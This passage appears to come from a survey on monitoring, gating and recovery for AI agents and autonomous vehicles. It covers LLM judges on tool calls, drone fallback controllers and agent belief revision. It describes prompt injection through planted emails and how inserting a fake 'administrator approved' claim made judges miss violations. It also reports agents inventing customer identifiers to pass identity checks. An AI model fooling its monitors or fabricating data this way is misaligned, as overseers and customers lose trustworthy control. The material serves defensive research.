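CoLFA works backwards from the final answer. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the answer, then uses recorded handovers and recurring distinctive numbers or phrases to look for earlier steps that supplied that agent's information. It replaces repeated text with references and adds a short overview of the whole run. A language model then chooses the decisive error from the selected steps. This takes about 7,000 tokens per Who&When run, fewer than any of the other methods, some of which used more than 100,000. But the model can't choose the decisive step if the selection leaves it out.

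With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA beat the next-best method on Who&When by only four runs out of 184. Its lead on LongRCA's 1,140 runs was also small, at two to three percentage points, but is less likely to be due to chance. Its guesses on LongRCA were still about 35 steps from the marked error on average.

BLADE estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks whether the agent used their information faithfully, introduced an error, repeated an existing one or repaired it. Its final judgement is based on the whole run and may overrule these findings. Guo and colleagues relate this last stage to model-based diagnosis, although BLADE has no model of how each agent should behave and relies on a language model's judgement throughout. Estimating which steps were connected gave mixed results by itself, but checking how agents used the information added 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points to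 step accuracy.

### How far to trust the scores

Some published scores are much higher because they come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* includes only errors that turned success into failure, so the decisive step is known with much more certainty than when people judge it afterwards.

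On such runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and handle files, BLADE identified 80.9 per cent of the decisive steps. On natural failures in the longer Who&When runs, which are also based on Magentic-One, it identified 31.0 per cent. Length explains part of the gap, since BLADE's accuracy on the artificial failures dropped to 56.1 per cent in runs of more than seven agent steps. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Guo and colleagues found that the original records revealed the answer in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, because one log still contained the text from before the insertion. They removed that log before testing.

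The natural failures have problems too. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that Who&When is small, covers few kinds of agents and tasks, and tends to have decisive errors near the start. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to requiring a single answer, and introduces a benchmark that records several experts' views and their reasons. The objection is strong. If one agent misreads an invoice's account number and a second agent fails to check it, correcting either mistake would prevent the bad payment. The usual definition blames the first agent because it acted earlier, but fixing the second may be more useful to the developer because it could also catch other misreadings.

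These benchmarks also don't test whether a method can recognise an attack. The error types in Who&When Pro cover perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination, and the labels always identify an agent's step. If the invoice-paying assistant obeyed an instruction planted in an email, the correct answer would be the step where it obeyed, not the email. Finding the email requires a record of where the account number came from.

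Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether correcting the steps they identify would make the failed runs succeed.

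## Stopping, correcting or replacing the agent's next action

A drone that may have lost its satellite signal has to act within a second, long before anyone can work out whether its receiver failed or somebody forged the signal. Designers therefore choose the response to each alarm in advance. The table gives the main options for the invoice-paying assistant and for a delivery drone.

| Response | Assistant | Drone |
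|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuse the payment | Ignore the command |
| Substitute | Save the payment as a draft | Lower the requested speed to the permitted maximum |
| Switch to a fallback | Let a fixed script pay only the regular suppliers | Hand over to a simple autopilot that hovers or lands |
| Restrict the choices | Offer only approved accounts as payees | Remove turns that would make a collision unavoidable |
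| Undo | Cancel a scheduled transfer | Fly back to the last safe position |
| Ask a person | Request approval | Call the operator |

Blocking works for the assistant because an unpaid invoice can usually wait. A drone in mid-air can't do nothing, so it needs a safe action to replace the one the gate blocked.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design gives a vehicle two controllers. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes the main one as built for performance, with no safety guarantees. The fallback controller gives up the mission and carries out a safety manoeuvre. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety argument depends only on the fallback controller and the switch between the two.

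The switch has to happen while the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The braking distance is v²/2b, or 10 metres, but switching at 10 metres would be too late. The monitor checks the distance only at intervals, and the brakes take a moment to respond. Let T be the longest time before braking could begin if the monitor lets the current check pass. During that time the main controller might do the worst thing possible, which is to accelerate at its maximum rate a. It may therefore stay in charge only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

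d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance covered before braking begins, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. If T is 0.2 seconds and a is 2 metres per second squared, the limit is 2.04 + 10.82, or about 12.9 metres. At 13 metres the main controller can stay in control until the next check, and at 12.5 metres the fallback must take over.

This guarantee depends on the monitor using accurate values for braking rate and distance. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the limit rises to 23.7 metres, so a monitor set for a dry road will switch far too late. If the distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the engineer should add half a metre to the limit. The monitor should also wait for a larger margin before it returns control, or the two controllers may keep taking over from each other.

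Stopping is usually safe for a ground vehicle, but a drone needs somewhere to land. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues point out that existing recovery controllers rely on preloaded safe destinations and fail if one turns out to be unsafe. They propose that a language model choose a landing site from the camera image, for example an empty roof instead of a crowded one. They give no results, and acknowledge that the model might choose somewhere unsafe or out of reach. Using the model would put an unverified component back into the fallback, so the safety argument would depend on the separate check they plan to add.

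### Removing unsafe actions from a learned policy

A shield leaves the learned policy in charge but removes the actions that could lead to a violation. Engineers can compute it from a model of the agent and its surroundings:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every other state in which all the available actions could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing new to mark.
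4. While the agent runs, remove any action that could lead to a marked state.

For example, a warehouse robot moves along a line of squares with a stairwell at square 5. At each step it moves 0, 1 or 2 squares, but this number can differ by at most one from the previous step. The robot is on square 2 and has just moved one square. Moving two squares would take it to square 4, which is solid floor, but it would then have to move at least one square on the next step and would fall into the stairwell. The shield therefore removes the two-square move at square 2, two steps before the fall, and lets the policy choose between staying still and moving one square.

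A filter that looked only one step ahead would have allowed the fatal move. But *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) points out that shields assume a simplified model of the world and a safety condition that software can check without error. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robot on a known floor, but not for the assistant, because nobody can list every email that might arrive next, and whether a message reveals private information is a matter of judgement.

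### Undoing an action or asking a person

Stopping a robot partway through a movement can be dangerous in a way that refusing a message is not, because the robot may be holding a heavy object over someone's foot. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore places a separate layer of software between the agent and the robot. The layer checks each action beforehand, monitors it while it happens, and can reverse it or hand control to a person. It was evidently better at refusing bad actions in advance than at detecting when permitted ones had gone wrong. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, it stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, the robot still continued unsafely in 22.2 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent without the layer.

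Some actions can be undone only for a while. The user can cancel a scheduled transfer, but not once a thief has withdrawn the money. Holding every payment to a new supplier for a day would give the user time to notice a fraudulent one, but it would also delay payments to honest new suppliers.

Asking a person helps only if that person has better information than the monitor. If the assistant describes the payment in its own words, it may repeat the false account details from the email, and the user will approve them. The approval request should show the exact payee and amount, and preferably where the account number came from. The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers.

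### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. When a run violates a safety property, the violation is certain by some point in the run, and earlier sections called the run up to that point a bad prefix. For example, "never pay an unapproved account" is a safety property, but "every payment is eventually confirmed" is not, because a missing confirmation could still come later.

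In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold an action back and release it later. To enforce the rule about confirmations, it withholds the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releases both together. If the agent never issues the confirmation, the monitor never releases the payment, so the rule still holds.

Ray shows that a gate on irreversible tool calls loses this extra power. He makes two demands of a gate. It must be sound, so that the actions it lets through never break the rule, and transparent, so that it never interferes with a run that would have obeyed the rule anyway. Now the agent requests a payment. If the gate allows it and no confirmation follows, the rule is broken and the gate can't recall the money. If the gate blocks it, it has interfered with an agent that may have been about to confirm.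 No gate can meet both demands for this rule. (Holding the payment back also assumes that the agent can carry on without the bank's reply, and tool-using agents normally wait for one.)

A developer can avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment instead of after it. Adding a deadline is less useful. It lets the monitor detect a missing confirmation, as with the request rule in the section on written rules, but the gate can't stop the deadline from passing or force the agent to confirm.

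Ray proves that a gate can meet both demands exactly when the rule is a safety property that some run can satisfy and the gate has enough memory to tell whether the actions so far are acceptable. A daily limit for each payee meets these conditions, because the gate needs only a running total per payee. If the limit is 500 euros and the assistant has already paid Acme 450 today, the gate allows a payment of 50 but blocks one of 60. Letting the gate replace one action with another does not extend the set of rules it can enforce, but it may make its interventions less disruptive.

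More expressive rules can be harder to check for mistakes. Developers would like software that warns them if a set of rules can never block anything, since that usually means a mistake. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether this is the case if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. A program can determine it for spending limits, quotas and bans that begin when the user withdraws permission, which is a good reason to keep a rule language simple.

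### When the judge makes mistakes

These guarantees depend on the gate having the relevant facts. To enforce a rule such as "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient", the gate has to rely on a judge, usually a language model, that sometimes misjudges whether a message contains personal information. The designer can then reduce misses only by accepting more false blocks. In this invented example, the judge gives each action one of three scores.

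| Judge's score | Share of violations | Share of acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 80% |
| Medium | 25% | 15% |
| High | 70% | 5% |

A gate that blocks only high-scoring actions misses 30 per cent of violations and blocks 5 per cent of acceptable actions. Blocking medium-scoring actions as well reduces the misses to 5 per cent but raises the false blocks to 20 per cent. The gate would have to block every action to catch all violations.

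Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that this trade-off has a limit. The best gate ranks actions by the likelihood ratio, which is how common a score is among violations divided by how common it is among acceptable actions (here 0.06, 1.7 and 14), and blocks those with the highest ratios first. No other rule using the same scores can produce fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. Improving on it requires better information and a judge able to use that information. Ray gave three judges pairs of actions that were identical except that one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 96.7 per cent of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56.1 per cent, and one with half a billion did no better than guessing.

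Ray also tested 23 judges on 97 user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. When he calibrated their thresholds to miss at most 5 per cent of violations, every judge had to block everything, because he had too few violations for calibration. A 5 per cent guarantee needs at least 19, and he used half of the 35, which is 17 or 18. At a limit of 10 per cent, a gate using Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations and blocked 78 per cent of legitimate requests.

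An attacker can make the judges miss many more violations. Ray edited the text that the judges read to include a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. A threshold calibrated on ordinary violations therefore gives no guarantee against an attacker who can write to the judge's input.

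### Why recordings without a gate are not enough

Kekatos and colleagues replayed old recordings, so they could not observe how a live agent would react to a block. Ray proves that no analysis of such recordings can reliably predict this reaction. Two agents running without a gate can produce identical recordings and get identical scores from the judge, yet after a block one gives up and the other tries a different violation. The second agent needs more interventions to stay safe, but developers can find this out only by running it with the gate in place.

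If the designer does know how the agent reacts, Ray's theory gives the best decision at each step, at least for systems with a limited number of states. The gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

where p is the probability that the action is a violation, λ is the cost of letting a violation through, and w is the cost of blocking an acceptable action. Γ is the difference that blocking makes to the expected cost of everything that follows. Suppose p is 0.3, λ is 10 and w is 2, so the left side is 3 − 1.4, or 1.6. If blocking makes no difference to later events, Γ is zero and the gate should block. If the agent tends to react to a block with several risky workarounds, Γ might be 2, and the gate should let the action through. Recordings without a gate can help to estimate p but can't reveal Γ.

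Ray then ran a small language-model agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and with each of two judges.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate stopped most attacks because it blocked most actions, harmful or not. The larger judge's gate was much less disruptive, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the 22 as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, although ordinary variation between runs could explain some of them.

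### Gates that raised task success

Many gates for software agents use fixed rules instead of a fallible judge. In AgentSpec, for example, developers write rules as triggers and conditions. For the assistant, the trigger could be a payment request and the condition an amount above 500 euros without approval. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for AgentSpec as having a moderate risk of bias, a grade they give to studies with curated benchmarks, few domains and no independent replication.

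Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that blocking actions can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, in which the agent must follow a written booking policy but the tools will carry out changes the policy forbids. In 78 per cent of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error.

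The four gates are short pieces of ordinary code that read the database before each change. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs, and from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent in a repeat test of 750 new runs. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

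Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate, plus a fifth that they left out of the main test. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoided the change.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Booking must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 100% |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 5% |
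| Limits on basic-economy bookings | 18 | 83% |
| Number of passengers must stay the same | 9 | 100% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation gate, the only one of the five whose removal lowered the success rate. A fixed rule can be consistently wrong. Of the baggage gate's 42 blocks, 40 stopped a change that the agent should have made.

Blocking an action can be enough to complete a task when the correct outcome is to change nothing. In one such task, a user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate passed all 16 attempts, while those without it passed at most one in 16. But in all five runs of another task, the agent repeated its blocked request until the run failed.

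The gates didn't help with τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden changes. Success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance, and a bug in one gate explains much of it. A developer who controls the tools would therefore do better to put such checks in them. The airline result is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, and because the reason given with each refusal may have helped the agent as much as the block did.

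### Blocking without a safe finish

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result on the older τ-bench. It counts a run as a safe success only if the agent completed the task without breaking any rule along the way. Reddy and colleagues instead judged the final state of the database, so an agent that skipped an identity check and then made the right change could still have passed.

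Sah and colleagues ran two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, through 2,970 episodes in three designs. In the strictest design, one copy of the model planned, another proposed each action, and a third checked the action against the airline's or shop's policy and sent it back if it failed. In most settings, fewer than 5 per cent of runs completed the task safely. The agents often got past the identity check by inventing a customer's identifier. Among runs with at least one intervention, the share that still completed the task ranged from 21 per cent on the simpler tasks to almost none in retail. The extra checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

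The paper's abstract reports that checking intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, and Dantas and colleagues repeat that figure. Elsewhere the paper describes it as the share of runs in which the system intercepted at least one such action, which doesn't measure how many others got through.

The checker was weaker than a real gate for two reasons. After refusing three attempts in a turn, the system carried out the last proposal anyway. The checker was also the same model as the agent, so it would probably miss many of the same errors. Ordinary code that compared each identifier with what the customer had typed would have caught the invented ones, and the researchers propose something similar. Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding rests on this single study and needs replication. It still supports measuring safe completion directly, because a count of blocked actions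 can look good even when customers get nothing done.

### Recovering a drone under attack

Recovery methods for drones can also stop a bad action without ensuring that the flight finishes safely. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) flew a simulated drone on a circular path at 30 metres, with instructions to stay above 25 metres and inside a set boundary. When they attacked its gyroscope, an earlier recovery method prevented a crash but left the drone flying at 15 metres, where it might hit a building or a tree. When they forged the satellite signal instead, the same method avoided an immediate crash but let the drone leave its permitted area.

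SpecGuard is a fallback controller that learns to obey the mission's rules during recovery. Its developers wrote 12 rules in signal temporal logic, such as keeping at least 5 metres from obstacles, and turned each into a reward for training. A plain reward of 1 for obeying and 0 for violating gives the controller no warning as it approaches a limit, so they used graded rewards. For the obstacle rule, the reward is 1 beyond 5 metres, and at a shorter distance f it is

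2 / (1 + e^(−k(f − 5))) − 1

If k is 1, for example, the reward is −0.46 at 4 metres and −0.91 at 2 metres, so the controller learns to turn away harder as it gets closer. Controllers trained with the plain reward broke a rule in about 25 per cent of cases even without an attack, while those trained with the graded reward broke no rules.

During an attack, recovery works as follows:

1. A separate detector raises the alarm, and a diagnosis program identifies the affected sensor.
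2. The software stops using that sensor and estimates the missing values from trusted earlier readings and a model of how the vehicle moves. It keeps using the other sensors.
3. SpecGuard takes over and steers the vehicle through the rest of its mission.
4. When the detector reports that the attack has ended, the original controller takes control back.

Dash and colleagues also trained SpecGuard against a simulated attacker that learned when and how strongly to attack. They compared the trained system with five earlier recovery methods on simulated vehicles. Overt attacks produce large, sudden false readings, while stealthy attacks produce false readings small enough to evade detection for a while.

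| Attack | Method | Rule violations | Missions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | SpecGuard | 13.5% | 92.1% |
| Overt | Earlier methods | 67–79% | 38–46% |
| Stealthy | SpecGuard | 14.8% | 90.4% |
| Stealthy | Earlier methods | 70–90% | 17–43% |

SpecGuard had no collisions in the overt tests, even in missions it failed to complete, whereas most of the earlier methods' failures ended in a collision. The comparison on rule violations is biased towards SpecGuard because the earlier methods were not designed to follow those rules, but SpecGuard also completed many more missions.

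The team also ran 20 attacked missions on a real drone and 20 on a real rover. The drone completed 90 per cent of its missions and the rover all of them, with no crashes. A mission counts as completed if the vehicle gets within 5 metres of its final waypoint, whatever happened on the way. The rover had a violation rate of 5 per cent, so it broke a rule in at least one of the missions it completed.

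Each attack affected only one type of sensor, and the researchers produced the attacks by altering readings in software. SpecGuard also depends on the detector and the diagnosis, which this study did not evaluate. If the diagnosis identifies the wrong sensor as compromised, the software will discard good readings and steer using the forged ones.

### Deciding whether a robot may carry on

Some attacks do too little harm to justify a stop. In *RobResilience*, Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026) built software that decides whether to stop a simulated PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. It lets the robot continue if no compromised part is essential to the current task and the robot's estimated performance is above a minimum. Otherwise, it looks for a set of parts whose repair would restore both conditions, and halts the robot if there is none.

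The performance estimate starts at 1 and falls with each compromised part:

performance = e^−(αc·kc + αb·kb)

Here kc is the number of essential parts under attack, kb is the number of other parts under attack, and the two α values set how much each part matters. In one scenario, the robot is driving when an attacker stops both arms. Neither arm is essential for driving, but with an αb of 0.2, performance falls to e^−0.4, or 0.67. This is below the minimum of 0.72, so the robot halts. If the software can restore one arm, performance recovers to 0.82 and the robot continues. In another scenario, the attacker stops the left wheels. Performance is 0.86, above the stricter minimum of 0.8 for essential parts, but the robot halts because it can't drive without those wheels.

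Imrell and colleagues ran eight scenarios and report that the software behaved as its definitions require, although the paper describes one scenario as completed in the text but as halted in a table. The tests do not show that the definitions lead to good decisions. The researchers assumed perfect detection and repairs that always work, and they chose the thresholds by hand. The estimate depends only on which parts are under attack, so an arm that moves a little slowly lowers it as much as an arm that has stopped.

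### False alarms and provoked fallbacks

A fallback that takes over needlessly can cause harm. A car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may cause a collision, and a drone that lands at every alarm may come down on a road. Designers should therefore test the fallback when nothing is wrong. Dash and colleagues did this by triggering SpecGuard with false alarms in 500 simulated missions without attacks, and it broke none of the mission rules.

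An intruder may also want the fallback to take over. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues base one of their examples on the loss of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, which Iran claims to have forced down with a cyberattack. In their example, a forged satellite signal makes a drone's altitude reading too high, so the drone descends and eventually lands. Their recovery controller detects that the reported altitude is inconsistent with the drone's own commands, and returns the drone to a safe height using predictions from a physical model. If the fallback had been to land at once, the attacker could have brought the drone down with any interference strong enough to raise an alarm, even without a convincing signal.

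RobResilience could have a similar weakness with an imperfect detector. It requires less evidence to declare an essential part compromised than to declare any other part compromised. This is sensible if the attacker wants to misuse the robot's wheels, but it also makes the false alarms most likely to halt the robot the easiest to provoke. If the assistant suspended all payments after one suspicious invoice, any stranger with the user's email address could stop the business from paying its suppliers. Quarantining only that invoice would limit the damage to one delayed payment.

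## How a detection changes the agent's beliefs, goals and plans

A gate can stop a bad action, but the agent may still hold the belief or follow the plan that led to it. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues tested, the agent repeated its blocked request until the run failed. To finish safely after an alarm, an agent usually has to change what it believes, what it is trying to achieve, or how it means to get there. The changes in this section last only for the current mission or task. (The next section covers lasting changes to rules and training.)

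### The MAPE-K loop

Kephart and Chess of IBM described in 2003 how computer systems might manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. For example, a system that detected errors after an upgrade would return to the older version by itself. The usual design for such systems is the MAPE-K loop, whose four steps share a knowledge base. IBM's 2004 lecture on the design lists policies, symptoms and plans as types of shared knowledge. The table shows what each step might read and write when the nuclear inspection rover gets a suspicious radiation reading.

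| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Expected readings and alarm thresholds | A symptom: the reading is far below the expected value |
| Analyse | Recent symptoms, models of the parts, past incidents | The likely cause and a request for a change |
| Plan | The request, the map and the mission's rules | A new route |
| Execute | The new route | Which steps the rover has completed, and their results |

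When the agent changes its plan, the monitor must also switch to the new plan. If a rover changes its route in response to an alarm and the monitor still checks its movements against the old one, the new route will trigger another alarm.

### What the planner needs from a verdict

The word "violated" gives a planner very little to work with. Suppose the rover has a map of readings from last month's inspection. At waypoints 1 to 3 its sensor agrees with the map. At waypoint 4 it reads 70 where the map shows 115, and at waypoint 5 it reads 90 where the map shows 180. A useful verdict would include:

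- the rule that the rover violated (readings should be within 20 of the map)
- when the problem began (at waypoint 4)
- how confident the monitor is (90 per cent)
- the suspected cause (a drifting sensor, not a real fall in radiation)
- how long the finding stays valid (until the sensor passes a check)

Each item affects what the rover should do. The starting time determines which earlier measurements it can keep. If radiation had really fallen, there would be nothing to repair. At 90 per cent confidence, a trip to test the sensor is worthwhile, whereas at 10 per cent the rover might take another reading instead. Without an expiry condition, the rover might distrust the sensor for the rest of the mission, or trust it again after a single normal reading.

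### One cycle with a faulty sensor

Some agents store their beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so an engineer can specify what the loss of a belief should trigger. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, use a language of this kind, in which each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. A plus sign adds a belief and a minus sign removes one. A plan for the rover, in simplified notation, might be:

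−sensor_ok : inspecting ← −inspecting, drive to entrance, wait for sensor_ok

If the rover stops believing that its sensor works while it is inspecting, it stops the inspection, drives to the entrance, and waits until it believes the sensor works again. With the invented readings above, the full cycle could go like this:

1. The rover withdraws the belief that its sensor works. It also withdraws the beliefs that waypoints 4 and 5 are "green", because both came from the suspect sensor. It keeps its beliefs about waypoints 1 to 3.
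2. Without a working sensor, the rover can't obey the rule to leave at 250. The planner therefore suspends the remaining inspections and looks for a route to the entrance. The shortest route passes a spot where the map shows 230, so the planner chooses a longer one.
3. The rover drives to the entrance, where engineers have left a weak radioactive source that should read 100. The sensor reads 50, which confirms the fault.
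4. The rover recalibrates the sensor, and the next three readings are 98, 101 and 99. It restores the belief that the sensor works and resumes the inspection.

The rover has to go back and measure waypoints 4 and 5 again rather than restore its old beliefs about them, because the repair does not correct measurements it has already taken. If the sensor had read 100 at the entrance before recalibration, the map would probably have been out of date, and the rover could have kept both measurements. In either case, the rover needs a record of which sensor each belief came from.

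### When the goal itself should change

The rover changed its route but kept its overall goal of inspecting the site. In *goal-driven autonomy*, an agent can also change its goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the idea, and *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) explains it with an example of a naval convoy delivering equipment.

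1. The agent compares what it expected with what it observes. It expected no other vessels, but an escort ship reports an unknown contact. This mismatch is called a discrepancy.
2. It looks for an explanation. The contact might be hostile, or it might be a fishing boat.
3. It forms new goals that fit the explanation, such as returning to port, or holding the convoy while escorts identify the contact.
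4. It ranks these against its existing goal and chooses which to pursue.

An agent that could only replan would look for another way to deliver the equipment, but a goal-driven agent may also decide to carry on as before.

The agent design ICARUS ranks goals by giving each a priority from 0 to 10, while MIDCA divides a goal's expected benefit by its expected cost. Suppose delivery has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, but the convoy has only an even chance of getting past the contact. The expected benefit is then 5, and the ratio is 1.25. If identifying the contact first has an expected benefit of 8 and a cost of 5, its ratio is 1.6, so the convoy should stop and identify the contact.

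Dannenhauer and colleagues' agent chooses the goal it is closest to achieving, because their research is about expectations, not priorities. This rule would be dangerous for the convoy, because if it were an hour from its destination, it would sail on past the unknown vessel.

Molineaux and colleagues tested their agent, ARTUE, in a Navy training simulation. They report that it performed well and that every component, including explanation and goal management, contributed. The explanation step still seems the most fragile, because an agent that mistakes a warship for a fishing boat will rank its goals using that false belief.

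### How an agent computes what to expect

An agent can derive its expectations from its plan. In the standard model, a state is a set of facts. Each action a has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, a set of facts it makes true (a⁺) and a set it makes false (a⁻). The state after the action is

s′ = (s \ a⁻) ∪ a⁺

which means the old facts, minus those the action removes, plus those it adds.

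Suppose the rover's plan is to open a storeroom door, pick up a sample container, drive to waypoint 5, photograph a barrel and fill the container. On the way to waypoint 5, it drops the container. Somebody also shuts the storeroom door, but the rest of the plan doesn't need it open. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe four ways to compute expectations, which give different results when the rover reaches waypoint 5.

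| Expectations | Facts checked on arrival | Dropped container | Shut door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual action | Effects of the last action and preconditions of the next: at waypoint 5, camera working | Missed until the sampling step | Ignored |
| Informed | Effects of all actions so far: door open, container on board, at waypoint 5 | Detected | Flagged |
| Goal-regressed | Everything the remaining steps need: container on board, at waypoint 5, camera working | Detected | Ignored |
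| State-based | Every fact in the predicted state | Detected | Flagged, with any other change |

Checking single actions finds the problem late, and checking the full state produces needless alarms. Dannenhauer and Munoz-Avila, in *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments*, looked for a way to check the whole course of a plan without comparing complete states. Goal-regressed expectations do best in this example, but they cover only what the current goal requires. They leave out the shut door, which will matter if the rover later has to return to the storeroom.

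Checking a fact can also take time and battery power. Dannenhauer and colleagues show that minimizing the time and power used for sensing is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An agent therefore has to settle for a reasonable choice of checks.

Exact predictions of measured quantities would cause constant false alarms. An underwater vehicle that expects to move at exactly 2 metres a second will find a discrepancy at 1.98. PHOBOS, a system that Dannenhauer and colleagues cite, gives such a vehicle upper and lower bounds instead, so that small variations don't make it reconsider its goals.

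### When a proof stops applying

Engineers sometimes prove in advance that an agent's program will behave safely, but the proof depends on assumptions about the world. Ferrando and colleagues built a monitor that checks those assumptions while the agent runs.

Their example is a cruise control agent that receives four true-or-false facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. A model checker can test the program against all 16 combinations at every step, but this takes a long time. The researchers therefore assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which rules out six of the 16 combinations.

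They wrote the assumptions as a *trace expression*, a formula that describes which sequences of events can occur. Software then generated both the model for the proof and the run-time monitor from this formula. The monitor updates the expression after each event, as in formula progression. If an event occurs that the expression doesn't allow, the world no longer matches the model.

The property to prove was that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe so again or brake.

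| Model of the world | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination, written by hand | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Any combination, from a trace expression | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| With the two assumptions | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The assumptions cut the time by about three-quarters. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), a shorter account of the work, reports different counts but nearly the same proportional reduction.

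The researchers then changed the agent so it could no longer override the driver. The property was now false in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions can stop the car from ever braking. But the model checker still proved it under the assumptions, which exclude such a driver. In a simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions caused a crash. The monitor reported the forbidden event as it occurred and identified the car as in an unverified state.

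The report did not prevent the crash, because this monitor only wrote to a log. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a deployed system should respond by handing control to a person or a failsafe, or by reasoning again about whether it is still safe. During testing, developers can instead correct the assumption and repeat the proof. A system can also lose a guarantee without being in danger. For example, a driver who presses both pedals violates an assumption, but the car may come to no harm.

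The monitor is only as reliable as its match with the model that the software also generates, and the researchers have not yet proved that this model behaves as the trace expression specifies. One printed formula shows a possible mismatch. Read literally, it requires the driver to be pressing exactly one of the two pedals at all times, so the proof would not cover a driver who presses neither, yet the monitor would accept that driver without an alarm.

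### Returning to correct behaviour

The Restore Invariant Approach also checks a condition continuously, but it includes a repair for when the condition fails. Eberhardinger, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Model-driven synthesis of monitoring infrastructure for reliable adaptive multi-agent systems*, describe the states in which a system works correctly as a corridor. The *invariant* that defines the corridor combines all the individual constraints:

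INV = φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ

If any constraint fails, the system has left the corridor. The agents involved enter a quiescent state, in which they perform no critical actions, until the software finds a new configuration that satisfies the invariant. This approach suits machines that can pause, unlike a drone in flight.

One failed constraint is enough to trigger the repair, so each agent can check its own constraints and nobody needs to monitor the entire system. In a power grid, for example, each controllable power plant can compare the grid's frequency with the ideal value and adjust its own output.

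Constraints can be hard or soft. In one example, the hard constraints are that an agent's value x must never exceed 100 and that at least one of its values y and z must stay below 200. The soft constraint is that both y and z should stay below 200, for economical operation. If y rises to 250 while z is 150, the agent has broken only the soft constraint, and the software can look for an improvement while the agent keeps working. If z then reaches 200 as well, the agent has broken a hard constraint and must stop for a repair.

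An *observer* carries out the monitoring and analysis steps of the MAPE-K loop, and a *controller* carries out planning and execution. Eberhardinger and colleagues can generate observers largely automatically from written constraints. Engineers still have to write the controller, whose task of finding a configuration that works is harder.

### Feedback to a language model

The plan of an agent built on a language model depends on the text it has read so far, and there is usually no separate list of beliefs to edit. The simplest way to change the plan is therefore to add the monitor's findings to that text. For the invoice-paying assistant, the added text might be "This account number comes from an email and is not on the approved list. Pay the other invoices and ask the user about this one."

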